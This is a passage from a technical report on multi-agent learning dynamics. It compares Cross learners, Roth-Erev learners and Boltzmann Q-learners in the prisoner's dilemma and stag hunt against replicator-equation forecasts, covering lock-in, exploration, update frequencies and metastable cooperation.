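The bottom row is the most worrying case for a forecaster. Two agents that already cooperate 99% of the time and learn with $\alpha = 0.1$ have a 72% chance of never defecting again, although the equation predicts that their cooperation will fall to 10% after 21 time units, or about 210 rounds. Near full cooperation, this chance is roughly $e^{-3.3(1-x)/\alpha}$, so it depends on the ratio of the probability of defecting, $1-x$, to the step size, $\alpha$.

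These figures are lower bounds on the chance of lock-in, since two agents can defect a few times and still settle on cooperation. There is also an upper bound. With the payoffs used here, the expected value of $e^{x/\alpha}$ never rises from one round to the next, whatever the other agent's probability of cooperating. It starts at $e^{x(0)/\alpha}$ and would have to reach $e^{1/\alpha}$ for the agent to settle on full cooperation, so the chance of that is at most

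$$e^{-(1-x(0))/\alpha}.$$

For an agent that starts at 90% with $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about 1 in 22,000, so the forecast of collapse is safe. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 37%, which leaves the outcome uncertain. The forecaster should then simulate the pair a few thousand times, which takes little compute for a rule this simple.

Lock-in also depends on the absolute level of the payoffs. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, but it affects a Cross learner, which reacts to the whole reward. For two agents that each start with a 99% chance of cooperating and have $\alpha = 0.1$, adding 0.5 to payoffs of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 raises the chance that neither ever defects from 51% to 78%, because each round of mutual cooperation then pays 0.8 instead of 0.3. An analyst who shifts payoffs for convenience should do so only in the equation, not in the simulated agents'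 rewards.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, examined lock-in for a broader family of learners, which become less likely to repeat an action if its reward falls below their aspiration level. Cross learning is the special case in which every reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the action. In one prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2, the averaged equation has a stable rest point at 37% cooperation. However, agents that reach full cooperation never leave it, because each earns 3 points, which is above the aspiration level, and a pair that gets close to full cooperation will probably end up there. The work began as an attempt to explain earlier simulations by Macy and Flache, in some of which every run locked into mutual cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the averaged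 equation is informative about the early and middle parts of a run, especially when learning is slow, but can be misleading about the end.

They also found that occasional mistakes in choosing actions can change the dynamics dramatically. That makes sense, since an agent that keeps making mistakes, or exploring on purpose, can't be certain to cooperate forever. (Chance can help cooperation among agents that remember the last round too, though by a different mechanism.)

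### Steps that shrink with experience

Agents that learn only from the actions they play don't always lock in. Whether they do depends on how their step size changes over time. In a model by the economists Roth and Erev, an agent keeps a running total for each action, called a *propensity*. It adds each reward to the propensity of the action that earned it, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their propensities. A reward of 3 changes the agent's behaviour a lot when the propensities sum to 10 and hardly at all when they sum to 10,000. On average, this rule also moves in the direction given by the replicator equation, but its steps shrink roughly as one over the number of rounds.

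Hopkins and Posch (2003) proved in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that, if all payoffs and initial propensities are positive, such agents have zero probability of converging to any rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. This rules out convergence to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also credit Beggs with a proof that these learners eliminate dominated strategies, so cooperation dies out with probability one.

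The infinite product shows why. The theorem needs positive payoffs, so we add 1 to the standard ones to get 6, 4, 2 and 1, and give each action a starting propensity of 1. After $n$ rounds of mutual cooperation, the propensity to cooperate is $1+4n$ and the propensity to defect is still 1, so the chance of defecting is $1/(2+4n)$. An infinite product of this kind is positive only if the chances of defecting have a finite sum. For Cross learners the sum is finite because the chances shrink geometrically. Here they shrink like $1/n$, so the sum is infinite and one of the agents eventually defects. The first defection can take a while, though, since the chance that neither agent has defected is about 2.4% after 100 rounds and still 0.24% after 10,000.

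The agents that are certain to defect eventually take longer to get there than Cross learners. For these payoffs, the averaged equation implies that each agent's total propensity must grow about 11,000-fold while cooperation falls from 90% to 10%. Agents with an initial total of 10 would need around 46,000 rounds, against 1,510 for Cross learners with $\alpha = 0.01$. After a training run of 10,000 rounds, these agents could therefore still be cooperating more often than the Cross learners.

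Ruling out the wrong end states leaves open whether agents follow the equation all the way to the right one. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, answered this for Roth and Erev's rule near a *strict* equilibrium, one where a player who switches alone does worse and not merely no better. Mutual defection is strict. Near such a point the equation's solutions converge exponentially fast, which corrects small random deviations before they accumulate. If the agents have already played $n_0$ rounds and are close enough to the equilibrium, the probability that they *ever* stray more than $\varepsilon$ from the equation's path is at most

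$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{j=n_0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{j^2},$$

where $C$ depends on the game. The sum is roughly $1/n_0$, so ten times as much experience cuts the bound to about a tenth. Börgers and Sarin's theorem has no counterpart to the word "ever", and Ianni states that the property fails for Cross learning because its step doesn't shrink.

Shrinking steps aren't sufficient, however. Hopkins and Posch describe a variant by Arthur in which the agent rescales its propensities after round $n$ so that they sum to $nC$, for some constant $C$. The steps again shrink like $1/n$, and the averaged equation is again the replicator equation. Suppose one action has a payoff of 2 and the other a payoff of 1, whatever the opponent does. Agents settle on the worse action with positive probability if $C$ is below 1, but with probability zero if $C$ exceeds every payoff. As before, this depends on whether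 a sum of probabilities is finite. When an agent keeps playing an action with payoff $u$, the probability of its other action falls roughly like $n^{-u/C}$, and these probabilities have a finite sum exactly when $u$ is larger than $C$.

A forecaster who needs the eventual outcome, not just the outcome after a given number of rounds, must know how fast an untried action's probability shrinks. The replicator equation alone doesn't determine this rate, because all three of these rules lead to the same equation.

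### Large steps

Large steps, like randomness, make real learners depart from the replicator equation, even if the analyst averages out all the randomness. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three deterministic rules that all approach the equation as their steps shrink. In the biological rule, types reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. In the imitation rule, agents copy a randomly observed agent that does better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The exponential weights rule, a standard online learning algorithm, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of the step size times the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

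In a congestion game with two options, where each option is better when most others choose the other one, the replicator equation leads from any mixed starting point to a single balance point, with a share $p$ choosing the first option. The biological rule also does so, at any step size, but exponential weights and imitation can overshoot. With payoffs scaled so that the gains from leaving the two crowded options add up to 1, exponential weights stops converging once the step exceeds $2/[p(1-p)]$, and so does imitation if $p$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. For $p = 0.45$ the threshold is about 8.1. As the step grows beyond the threshold, the shares first alternate between two values, then cycle among four, and so on. With large enough steps, exponential weights becomes chaotic unless $p$ is exactly one half, while imitation does so only for $p$ fairly close to one half. *Chaotic* here means that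 there is an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that come arbitrarily close and separate again infinitely often.

Steps above 8 are extreme, but much smaller ones can ruin a long forecast in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation predicts play that circles the equilibrium forever without approaching it or moving away. Garrido-Merchán ran exponential weights on this game with a step of 0.1, and a standard measure of distance from the equilibrium rose from 0.04 to 1.2 in 2,000 steps. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, point out that Cross learners also leave the equation's path quickly in such games and can't learn an equilibrium in which agents mix their actions. They add a small pull towards fixed probabilities to Cross learning, and prove that the resulting rule keeps returning close to such equilibria even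 though its steps don't shrink.

The prisoner's dilemma has no balance point to overshoot, because defecting yields a higher payoff at every level of cooperation. Under all three of Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's rules, the share of cooperators falls at every step, provided the imitation rule's step is small enough to keep the shares between 0 and 1. The step size does affect how fast the share falls. The table shows the result of applying each rule once, with a step of 5, to a population at 90% cooperation, using the standard payoffs divided by 5.

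| | Cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replicator equation, 5 time units | 60% |
| Biological rule | 86% |
| Imitation | 73% |
| Exponential weights | 57% |

An analyst who knew only that the agents' rule had the replicator equation as its limit would predict the right direction in all three cases. Under the biological rule, however, the analyst would expect a fall of 30 percentage points, when the actual fall was 4. Cross learners can't take steps this large, since $\alpha$ is at most 1, and for them the main danger of a large step is lock-in.

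## The replicator equation for Q-learning with exploration

Cross learners adjust their action probabilities directly, so a probability can shrink to almost nothing and never recover. Q-learners instead estimate what each action is worth and turn the estimates into probabilities, usually with some randomness. This randomness adds a second term to the replicator equation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, that term keeps agents cooperating indefinitely, but always less than half the time.

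### From Q-values to probabilities

In a game with a single state, a Q-learner keeps one number per action, its Q-value. After playing action $i$ and receiving reward $r$, it makes the update

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_j Q_j - Q_i\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The bracket compares the reward, plus the discounted value of playing on, with the agent's previous estimate. The Q-values of the other actions stay the same.

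Under *Boltzmann exploration*, the agent then plays action $i$ with probability

$$x_i = \frac{e^{Q_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{Q_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. With two actions only the gap between the Q-values matters, and the probability of cooperating is $x = 1/(1+e^{(Q_D-Q_C)/\tau})$. If cooperating has a Q-value of 2 and defecting a Q-value of 1, the agent cooperates 97% of the time at $\tau = 0.3$, 73% at $\tau = 1$ and 52% at $\tau = 10$.

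Suppose this agent has $\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$, and it cooperates with a defector. Its reward of 0 lowers $Q_C$ from 2 to 1.8, which reduces the agent's probability of cooperating from 73% to 69%. The same reward would leave a Cross learner unchanged, because Cross learning doesn't compare rewards with expected rewards.

### Deriving the equation

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, linked this rule to the replicator equation. For two actions the derivation takes a few lines. As before, $u_C$ and $u_D$ are the average rewards from the two actions. Let $M$ be the larger of the two Q-values. If the agent updates *both* Q-values every round, their average changes per round are

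$$\Delta Q_C = \alpha(u_C + \gamma M - Q_C), \qquad \Delta Q_D = \alpha(u_D + \gamma M - Q_D).$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $\gamma M$. The log-odds of cooperating, $L = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, equal $(Q_C - Q_D)/\tau$, so for small steps

$$\dot{L} = \alpha\left[\frac{u_C-u_D}{\tau} - L\right],$$

with time measured in rounds. Multiplying by $x(1-x)$ turns this back into an equation for the probability:

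$$\dot{x} = \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\,x(1-x)(u_C-u_D) \;-\; \alpha\,x(1-x)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The derivation assumes that both Q-values change every round, but an ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it played. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, avoid this problem by letting the agent sample its actions during each short interval and update every Q-value at the end. They warn in a footnote that rarely played actions would otherwise get few updates. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, point out that the 2003 derivation made the assumption without stating it. The assumption fails for ordinary Q-learners, sometimes badly, and the next section tests it.

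Sato and Crutchfield derived an equation of the same form for agents whose memories fade. Their agents add each reward to a running total for the action, lose a fraction $\alpha$ of the total each step, and choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as the temperature. With perfect memory, $\alpha$ is zero and the equation reduces to the plain replicator equation. Slow learning gives these agents time to sample every action.

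### Selection and exploration

For any number of actions, the equation for the first agent is

$$\dot{x}_i = \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\,x_i\big[(A\mathbf{y})_i - \mathbf{x}^{\top}A\mathbf{y}\big]}_{\text{selection}} \;-\; \underbrace{\alpha\,x_i\Big[\ln x_i - \sum_k x_k\ln x_k\Big]}_{\text{exploration}}.$$

(Goll and colleagues print the average payoff in the selection term without weighting each action by its probability, so it is safer to copy the equation from Kianercy and Galstyan.)

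The selection term is the earlier replicator equation multiplied by $\alpha/\tau$. The exploration term pushes the action probabilities towards equality. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that the two terms together are an ordinary replicator equation for a modified game, in which each action's payoff includes a bonus of $-\tau\ln x_i$. The bonus grows without limit as an action becomes rare. At $\tau = 1$ and 1% cooperation, the bonus for cooperating is 4.6 points larger than the bonus for defecting, while defecting has only about a 1-point higher payoff in the original game. Cooperation therefore rises from 1%, which never happens under the plain replicator equation.

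Some papers put $\tau$ in the numerator and write $e^{\tau Q}$, so a higher value means less exploration. *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics* ('t Hoen and Tuyls, 2004) does this, and its $\tau = 10$ is a temperature of 0.1 in this report's notation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, mixing up the conventions would change a forecast of 0.005% cooperation into one of 46%.

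'T Hoen and Tuyls also ran Q-learners with that setting, in a game where two agents do best by choosing different tasks. They started the learners from 25 combinations of probabilities, and all ended up dividing the tasks as the equation predicted. This supports the equation's predictions about end states in one game, but not about timing.

### Cooperation in the standard game

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the advantage of defecting is $1+y$ points. (Q-learning doesn't require rewards between 0 and 1, so there is no need to divide by 5.) If both agents have the same temperature, they come to rest at the same probability $x$, where $L = -(1+x)/\tau$. Rearranging gives

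$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+x)/\tau}}.$$

As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the left side increases and the right side decreases, so there is exactly one solution. The agents also can't rest at different cooperation rates. With these payoffs, a 10-point change in one agent's rate moves the other's resting rate by less than 2.5 points, which is too little to sustain a gap between their rates.

| Temperature | Cooperation at rest | Average points per round |
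|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.29 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 34% | 1.90 |
| 10 | 46% | 2.18 |

More exploration leaves both agents better off, because their random choices include some cooperation that neither would choose for its own reward. The cooperation rate at rest stays below 50% at any temperature, because defecting always earns a higher reward, which makes the log-odds of cooperating negative. If Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma keep cooperating most of the time, either they haven't settled yet or this equation doesn't describe them.

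To find the temperature that produces a given rate, an analyst can turn the formula round:

$$\tau = \frac{1+x}{\ln\frac{1-x}{x}}.$$

For example, keeping cooperation below 1% requires a temperature below about 0.22. For other payoffs, $(1-x)(P-S)+x(T-R)$ replaces $1+x$ in both formulas. The rest point depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so dividing the payoffs by 5 at $\tau = 1$ increases cooperation from 23% to 43%, just as raising the temperature to 5 would.

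The discount factor doesn't appear in these results because the agents don't remember the previous round. In the equation, defecting now doesn't change the other agent's expected next action, so both actions have the same future value, which cancels when comparing them. In the tit-for-tat example, a longer future made cooperation easier to sustain because the players responded to the previous round.

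If the temperatures differ, the agent that explores less earns more. When A's temperature is 0.3 and B's is 10, A cooperates 0.7% of the time and earns about 2.9 points a round, while B cooperates 47% of the time and earns about 0.55.

### The path to the rest point

Two agents that start at 90% cooperation with $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ should fall to 50% after about 84 rounds and to 25% after about 270. Starting at 99% delays the fall by 46 rounds, and starting at 99.9% delays it by another 30. For Cross learners, each tenfold cut in the initial rate of defection added roughly the same number of rounds. For Q-learners, each cut adds fewer rounds than the last because the exploration term is stronger the closer an agent is to playing one action with certainty.

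The forecast also rules out permanent cycles. Kianercy and Galstyan show that when the two agents' log-odds are plotted against each other, any patch of starting points shrinks steadily in area as the agents learn. A closed cycle would enclose a patch whose area stayed the same, so no cycle can exist in a game with two agents and two actions. They believe that Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel (2006), in *An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games*, mistook slow convergence for cycling. Because the standard game has no cycles and only one rest point, the agents approach that point wherever they start.

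Some prisoner's dilemmas have more than one rest point, though. If the reward for defecting on a cooperator is 20 instead of 5, and both agents have a temperature of 1.5, the symmetric rest point, at 12% cooperation, is unstable. In each of the two stable rest points, one agent cooperates 28% of the time and the other 2%, and a small initial difference determines which agent cooperates more. This game is a counterexample to Kianercy and Galstyan's claim that any game with one Nash equilibrium has a single rest point when the agents' temperatures are equal. A forecaster with unusual payoffs should therefore solve both agents' equations without assuming that $x = y$.

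### The rest point as an equilibrium

Economists have a name for the points where Boltzmann Q-learners come to rest. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and responds in this way to the other players' actual behaviour. The version with Boltzmann probabilities is the *logit* quantal response equilibrium. For every player and action it requires

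$$x_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}},$$

where $u_i$ is the average payoff of action $i$ given what the others do. This is the Boltzmann rule with true average payoffs in place of the agent's estimates.

For example, in the standard game at $\tau = 1$, an agent whose opponent cooperates 22.7% of the time earns 0.68 points on average by cooperating and 1.91 by defecting. The gap of 1.23 makes the odds of defecting $e^{1.23}$, or about 3.4 to 1, so the agent also cooperates 22.7% of the time.

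As the temperature falls to zero, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, and as the temperature rises without limit, players choose all their actions equally often. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) credits both results to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). Goll and colleagues note that people's choices in experiments sometimes come close to such equilibria. Forecasters can use software for computing quantal response equilibria to find the rest points of this learning equation.

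### Abrupt changes in behaviour

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate changes smoothly with the temperature. In games with more than one Nash equilibrium, a slight change in temperature can remove a rest point altogether. Leonardos and Piliouras analyse a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 3 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, a hare hunter gets 2 against a stag hunter, and two hare hunters get 1.5 each. Stag is the better choice when the other agent hunts stag more than 60% of the time. With equal temperatures, the rest points satisfy

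$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{2.5x-1.5}{\tau},$$

where $x$ is the probability of hunting stag. Plotted against $x$, the right side is a straight line that gets flatter as the temperature rises. A steep line crosses the curve on the left side three times, and a flatter one crosses it only once.

| Temperature | Stable, mostly hare | Unstable | Stable, mostly stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.7% | 70% | 95% |
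| 0.35 | 1.5% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.37 | 1.9% | none | none |
| 1.00 | 35% | none | none |

The upper two rest points meet and vanish when the line just touches the curve, which requires $2.5/\tau = 1/[x(1-x)]$. This happens at a temperature of about 0.363, according to Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas. Two agents that hunt stag 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.35 will therefore end up hunting it 2% of the time at 0.37.

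The collapse may be slow. Just above the critical temperature, the selection and exploration terms nearly cancel around 82% stag, so the agents' behavior changes slowly there. At $\tau = 0.37$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, they take about 2,400 rounds to fall from 88% to 60%. Someone who raised the temperature slightly and watched for a thousand rounds could conclude that cooperation had survived.

Lowering the temperature again doesn't return the agents to stag. At the remaining rest point, they choose stag less than 50% of the time at every temperature, and stag is the better choice only above 60%. As exploration fades, they therefore settle on hare and earn 1.5 each instead of 3. Leonardos and Piliouras found this permanent switch in simulations where exploration rose and then fell to zero. They also show that one agent can cause it by exploring enough, even if the other hardly explores. Many training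 runs start with high exploration and gradually reduce it. In this game, that schedule leads to hare from any starting point if the initial exploration is high enough.

In other games, the same schedule helps cooperation. In Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt, two stag hunters get 6 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, a hare hunter gets 3 against a stag hunter, and two hare hunters get 2 each. Stag is the better choice when the other agent hunts it more than 40% of the time. Above a temperature of about 0.73, only the mostly-stag rest point remains, so a period of high exploration moves hare hunters to stag permanently. In symmetric games of this kind, the forecaster can predict which action agents will mostly play after such a period by calculating which one earns more against an opponent that picks each action half the time.

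## Checking how often each Q-value is updated

The equation in the previous section assumes that both of an agent's Q-values change every round. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just played, so its estimate for a rarely played action can stay out of date for thousands or millions of rounds. As a result, the agent's behavior can change in the opposite direction from the one the equation predicts, and a smaller step size doesn't prevent this.

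### How update frequency enters the equation

An agent that cooperates with probability $x$ revises $Q_C$ in a fraction $x$ of rounds and $Q_D$ in the other $1-x$. With $M$ again the larger of the two Q-values, the average changes per round are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta Q_C] = \alpha\,x\,(u_C+\gamma M-Q_C), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta Q_D] = \alpha\,(1-x)\,(u_D+\gamma M-Q_D).$$

The factors $x$ and $1-x$ are the *update frequencies*, and the earlier derivation left them out.

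Suppose A cooperates 90% of the time and B 70%, with $\tau = 1$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and the standard payoffs. A's Q-values are 1.1 for cooperating and −1.1 for defecting. Against B, cooperating earns A 2.1 points on average and defecting earns 3.8. If A updated both Q-values every round, $Q_C$ would rise by $1.9\alpha$ and $Q_D$ by $5.8\alpha$, so A would cooperate less. But A updates $Q_D$ only when it defects, which is in a tenth of rounds. On average, $Q_D$ therefore rises by about $0.6\alpha$ per round and $Q_C$ by $1.7\alpha$, so A cooperates more. The step size $\alpha$ multiplies both changes, so reducing it slows the shift towards cooperation but doesn't reverse it.

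The discount factor also matters again once update frequencies are included. The term $\gamma M$ is now weighted by $x$ in the change to one Q-value and by $1-x$ in the change to the other, so it cancels only when the agent plays both actions equally often. The dynamics therefore depend on the overall level of the Q-values as well as the gap between them, and two cooperation probabilities are no longer enough to describe two agents.

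Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, isolated the effect in a learner with no opponent. One action gave a reward of −1 and the other gave a reward of 1. They held the learner's action probabilities fixed for 1,000 rounds and compared its Q-values with those of an idealised learner that updated both values every round. The error was smallest when the learner played both actions equally often, and it grew rapidly as the learner favoured one. Doubling or quadrupling the step size didn't remove this pattern.

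The update rule can also determine the prices that competing firms charge. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) discusses simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which two firms always charged the price with the highest Q-value. Prices stayed above the competitive level when each firm updated only the Q-value of the price it had charged, but converged to that level when each firm also updated the Q-values of the other prices, using what those prices would have earned.

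### Changing the algorithm to fit the equation

Kaisers and Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm instead of the equation. Their *frequency-adjusted Q-learning* takes larger steps for rarer actions. After playing action $i$, the agent makes the update

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,\min\!\left(\frac{\beta}{x_i},\,1\right)\big[r+\gamma\max_j Q_j-Q_i\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. An action with probability $x_i$ above $\beta$ gets an update in a fraction $x_i$ of rounds, with a step of $\alpha\beta/x_i$. The two factors of $x_i$ cancel, so every Q-value moves at the same average rate, and the previous section's equation applies with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. If both constants are 0.1, for example, the forecast is the same as for a step of 0.01.

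The minimum in the formula keeps the step bounded, but it also limits where the correction works. Abdallah and Kaisers point out that the algorithm behaves like ordinary Q-learning once an action's probability falls below $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an agent that cooperates 99% of the time updates $Q_D$ at only a tenth of the intended rate. A forecaster should therefore check that both probabilities stay above $\beta$ along the whole predicted path, including at the rest point. At a temperature of 0.3, for example, the rest point has 3% cooperation, which is below $\beta = 0.1$.

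Abdallah and Kaisers propose a different adjustment, in which the agent behaves as if it had repeated each update $1/x_i$ times. When $1/x_i$ is a whole number, this equals a single update with a step of $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/x_i}$. The step can't exceed 1, so the method needs no cap, but it can still be large. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and an action played 1% of the time, the step is about 0.63, so one unusual reward moves the estimate a long way.

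Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, proved that learners using an earlier version of the frequency adjustment converge almost surely in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players receive the same payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is neither, so these proofs don't cover it.

Garrido-Merchán describes the equation as exact for frequency-adjusted Q-learning in the limit of small steps, and as an approximation for ordinary Q-learning. "Approximation" understates the possible error, because the equation can also predict the wrong end state for ordinary Q-learners.

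### Two million rounds of cooperation

Goll and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1, a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8. The old equation predicts that both agents will settle at 23% cooperation within a few hundred rounds, whatever their starting probabilities.

In one run, the agents started at 50% and 48% cooperation. They soon reached a lopsided state, with one agent cooperating about a quarter of the time and the other almost never. After about 70,000 rounds they began to oscillate, and the oscillations continued indefinitely. In another run, the agents started at 90% and 70% and appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. About two million rounds later they fell into the same lopsided state, then began to oscillate. These are single runs of a random process, and the timings vary from run to run.

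To explain the runs, Goll and colleagues kept the update frequencies in the model. Each agent has two Q-values, so there are four variables, and each changes every round by its average update:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,x_i\,\big[u_i+\gamma\max_j Q_j-Q_i\big].$$

Here $x_i$ comes from the agent's own Q-values through the Boltzmann rule, and $u_i$ depends on the other agent's current probabilities. The model reproduces the long cooperative phase, the lopsided phase and the oscillations. It gives the right overall timescale but can't predict when the collapse will happen in a particular run.

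The cooperative phase is *metastable*, meaning that it looks settled for a long time but is certain to end. While both agents cooperate, $Q_C$ approaches $R/(1-\gamma) = 15$. A defection would earn 5 now plus a discounted 12 for the future, so an up-to-date $Q_D$ would be 17. In general, the up-to-date $Q_D$ exceeds $Q_C$ by $T-R$, which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation lasts only because the agents defect too rarely to keep $Q_D$ up to date.

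Suppose $Q_D$ has got stuck at 2.5 while $Q_C$ is at 15. The agent then defects about once in 270,000 rounds. Each defection raises $Q_D$ by about 0.145, which makes the next one about 16% more likely. Adding up the successive waits gives a rough formula for the time left:

$$\text{rounds remaining} \approx \frac{\tau\,e^{g/\tau}}{\alpha\,d},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two Q-values and $d$ is how far the neglected value lies below its up-to-date level. With $g = 12.5$ and $d = 14.5$, this gives about 1.9 million rounds, close to the length of the phase in the run. If $Q_D$ had got stuck one point lower, the phase would last about two and a half times as long, so luck in the first few hundred rounds has a large effect on the timing.

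The formula also shows why the discount factor has such a large effect on how long the phase lasts. At $\gamma = 0$, $Q_C$ only reaches 3, and if $Q_D$ is at 0 the phase lasts about 400 rounds. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q_C$ reaches 30, and with $Q_D$ at 2.5 the phase would last about three trillion rounds. Halving the step size only doubles the length of the phase.

### The effect of the initial Q-values

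Two agents with the same starting probabilities can behave differently if their Q-values start at different levels. At a temperature of 1, Q-values of 1.1 for cooperating and −1.1 for defecting give 90% cooperation, and so do 26.1 and 23.9. Goll and colleagues compared starts centred on 0, the lowest possible discounted reward, with starts centred on $5/(1-0.8) = 25$, the highest. They saw metastable cooperation in some runs with the low starts but in none with the high starts.

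When Q-values start low, almost any reward raises the value of the action that earned it, so the agent plays that action more often and neglects the other, much as Cross learners lock in. When they start high, rewards fall short of the estimate, so playing an action lowers its value and the agent returns to the other one. This keeps both estimates fairly current. The later oscillations still appeared from both high and low starts at $\gamma = 0.8$. At $\gamma = 0$, runs from both starts ended near the old equation's rest point but didn't follow the path it predicts.

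### One oscillation, step by step

In the run that began at 50% and 48%, the two agents, A and B, both start with Q-values near 0. Defecting earns more, so $Q_D$ grows faster than $Q_C$ for both agents and cooperation falls. B's cooperation falls slightly faster and soon gets close to zero.

It helps to calculate each agent's *target values*, the levels its Q-values would reach if the other agent stopped changing:

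| | A's targets when B almost never cooperates | B's targets when A cooperates 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 4 | 9.1 |
| Defecting | 5 | 10.4 |

A's targets differ by 1 point, which at this temperature means cooperating 27% of the time. B's targets differ by 1.3 points, so B should cooperate about 22% of the time. But B almost never cooperates, so its $Q_C$ is rarely updated and stays far below its target of 9.1, while its $Q_D$ quickly reaches 10.4. If $Q_C$ is stuck at 2, the formula for the remaining time gives about 63,000 rounds, close to the 70,000 in the run.

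B's rare acts of cooperation slowly raise its $Q_C$, and eventually B cooperates noticeably often. That increases A's rewards from both actions. A defects in most rounds, so its $Q_D$ rises quickly while its $Q_C$ lags behind. The gap between A's two Q-values widens, and A almost stops cooperating.

Now B's rewards fall. B is still mostly defecting, so its $Q_D$ drops quickly towards 5, while its $Q_C$ stays near the higher level it reached when A was more cooperative. The gap between $Q_D$ and $Q_C$ closes, and B's cooperation rises sharply. B now cooperates more than A, which almost never cooperates, and the same sequence begins with the roles reversed. Later swings are shorter than the first.

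Each agent reacts to a mixture of recent and outdated evidence about the other. When A goes from never cooperating to cooperating 27% of the time, both of B's targets rise by more than 5 points, but the difference between them rises by less than 0.3. If B updated both values equally often, the common rise would cancel out and A's learning would cause little trouble. But B updates the value of the action it plays most more often, so much of the rise reaches that value first, and B mistakes a general improvement for an advantage of that action. The coupled replicator equations include the other agent's learning, but they only describe agents whose estimates all keep up with it at the same rate.

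### When the rest point becomes unstable

The four-variable model has the same rest point as the old equation (23% cooperation at a temperature of 1) because the update frequencies multiply a bracket that is zero there. The frequencies do affect whether the agents stay near that point. Goll and colleagues found that it is stable for discount factors up to about 0.75. Above that, a small difference between the agents grows until they follow a stable cycle around the rest point. Above about 0.95, the difference grows steadily instead of spiralling outwards.

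The threshold also depends on the temperature. Put one agent slightly above the rest point and the other equally far below it, and keep only first-order terms. For small steps and the standard payoffs, the difference shrinks when

$$\gamma < \frac{1}{1-x}-\frac{x(4-7x)}{\tau},$$

where $x$ is the cooperation rate at rest.

| Temperature | Cooperation at rest | Stable for discount factors below |
|---|---|---|
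| 0.3 | 3% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 34% | 1 (always stable) |

Even if the dynamics are stable near the rest point, the agents may not get there soon, because a long metastable phase can come first. A discount factor of zero also doesn't guarantee stability in other games. Goll and colleagues mention that a public goods game with several agents can produce similar behaviour even at $\gamma = 0$.

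A forecaster who simulates the model should start the agents at slightly different probabilities. Agents that start with identical probabilities stay identical in the model and approach the rest point even when it is unstable, whereas real agents soon differ because their actions are random.

### Checking a real system

Which model to use depends on how the code updates the Q-values. If each update changes only the value of the action played, and the step size doesn't depend on that action's probability, the agents are ordinary Q-learners and the four-variable model is the one to use. If the step size grows as the action becomes less likely, or if the agents update every action's value using what that action would have earned, the replicator equation is the better choice.

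Batching makes ordinary Q-learners behave more like the old equation. An agent that plays $B$ rounds before each update revises every action that it played at least once in the batch. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, give the probability that an action with probability $x_i$ gets an update:

$$1-(1-x_i)^B.$$

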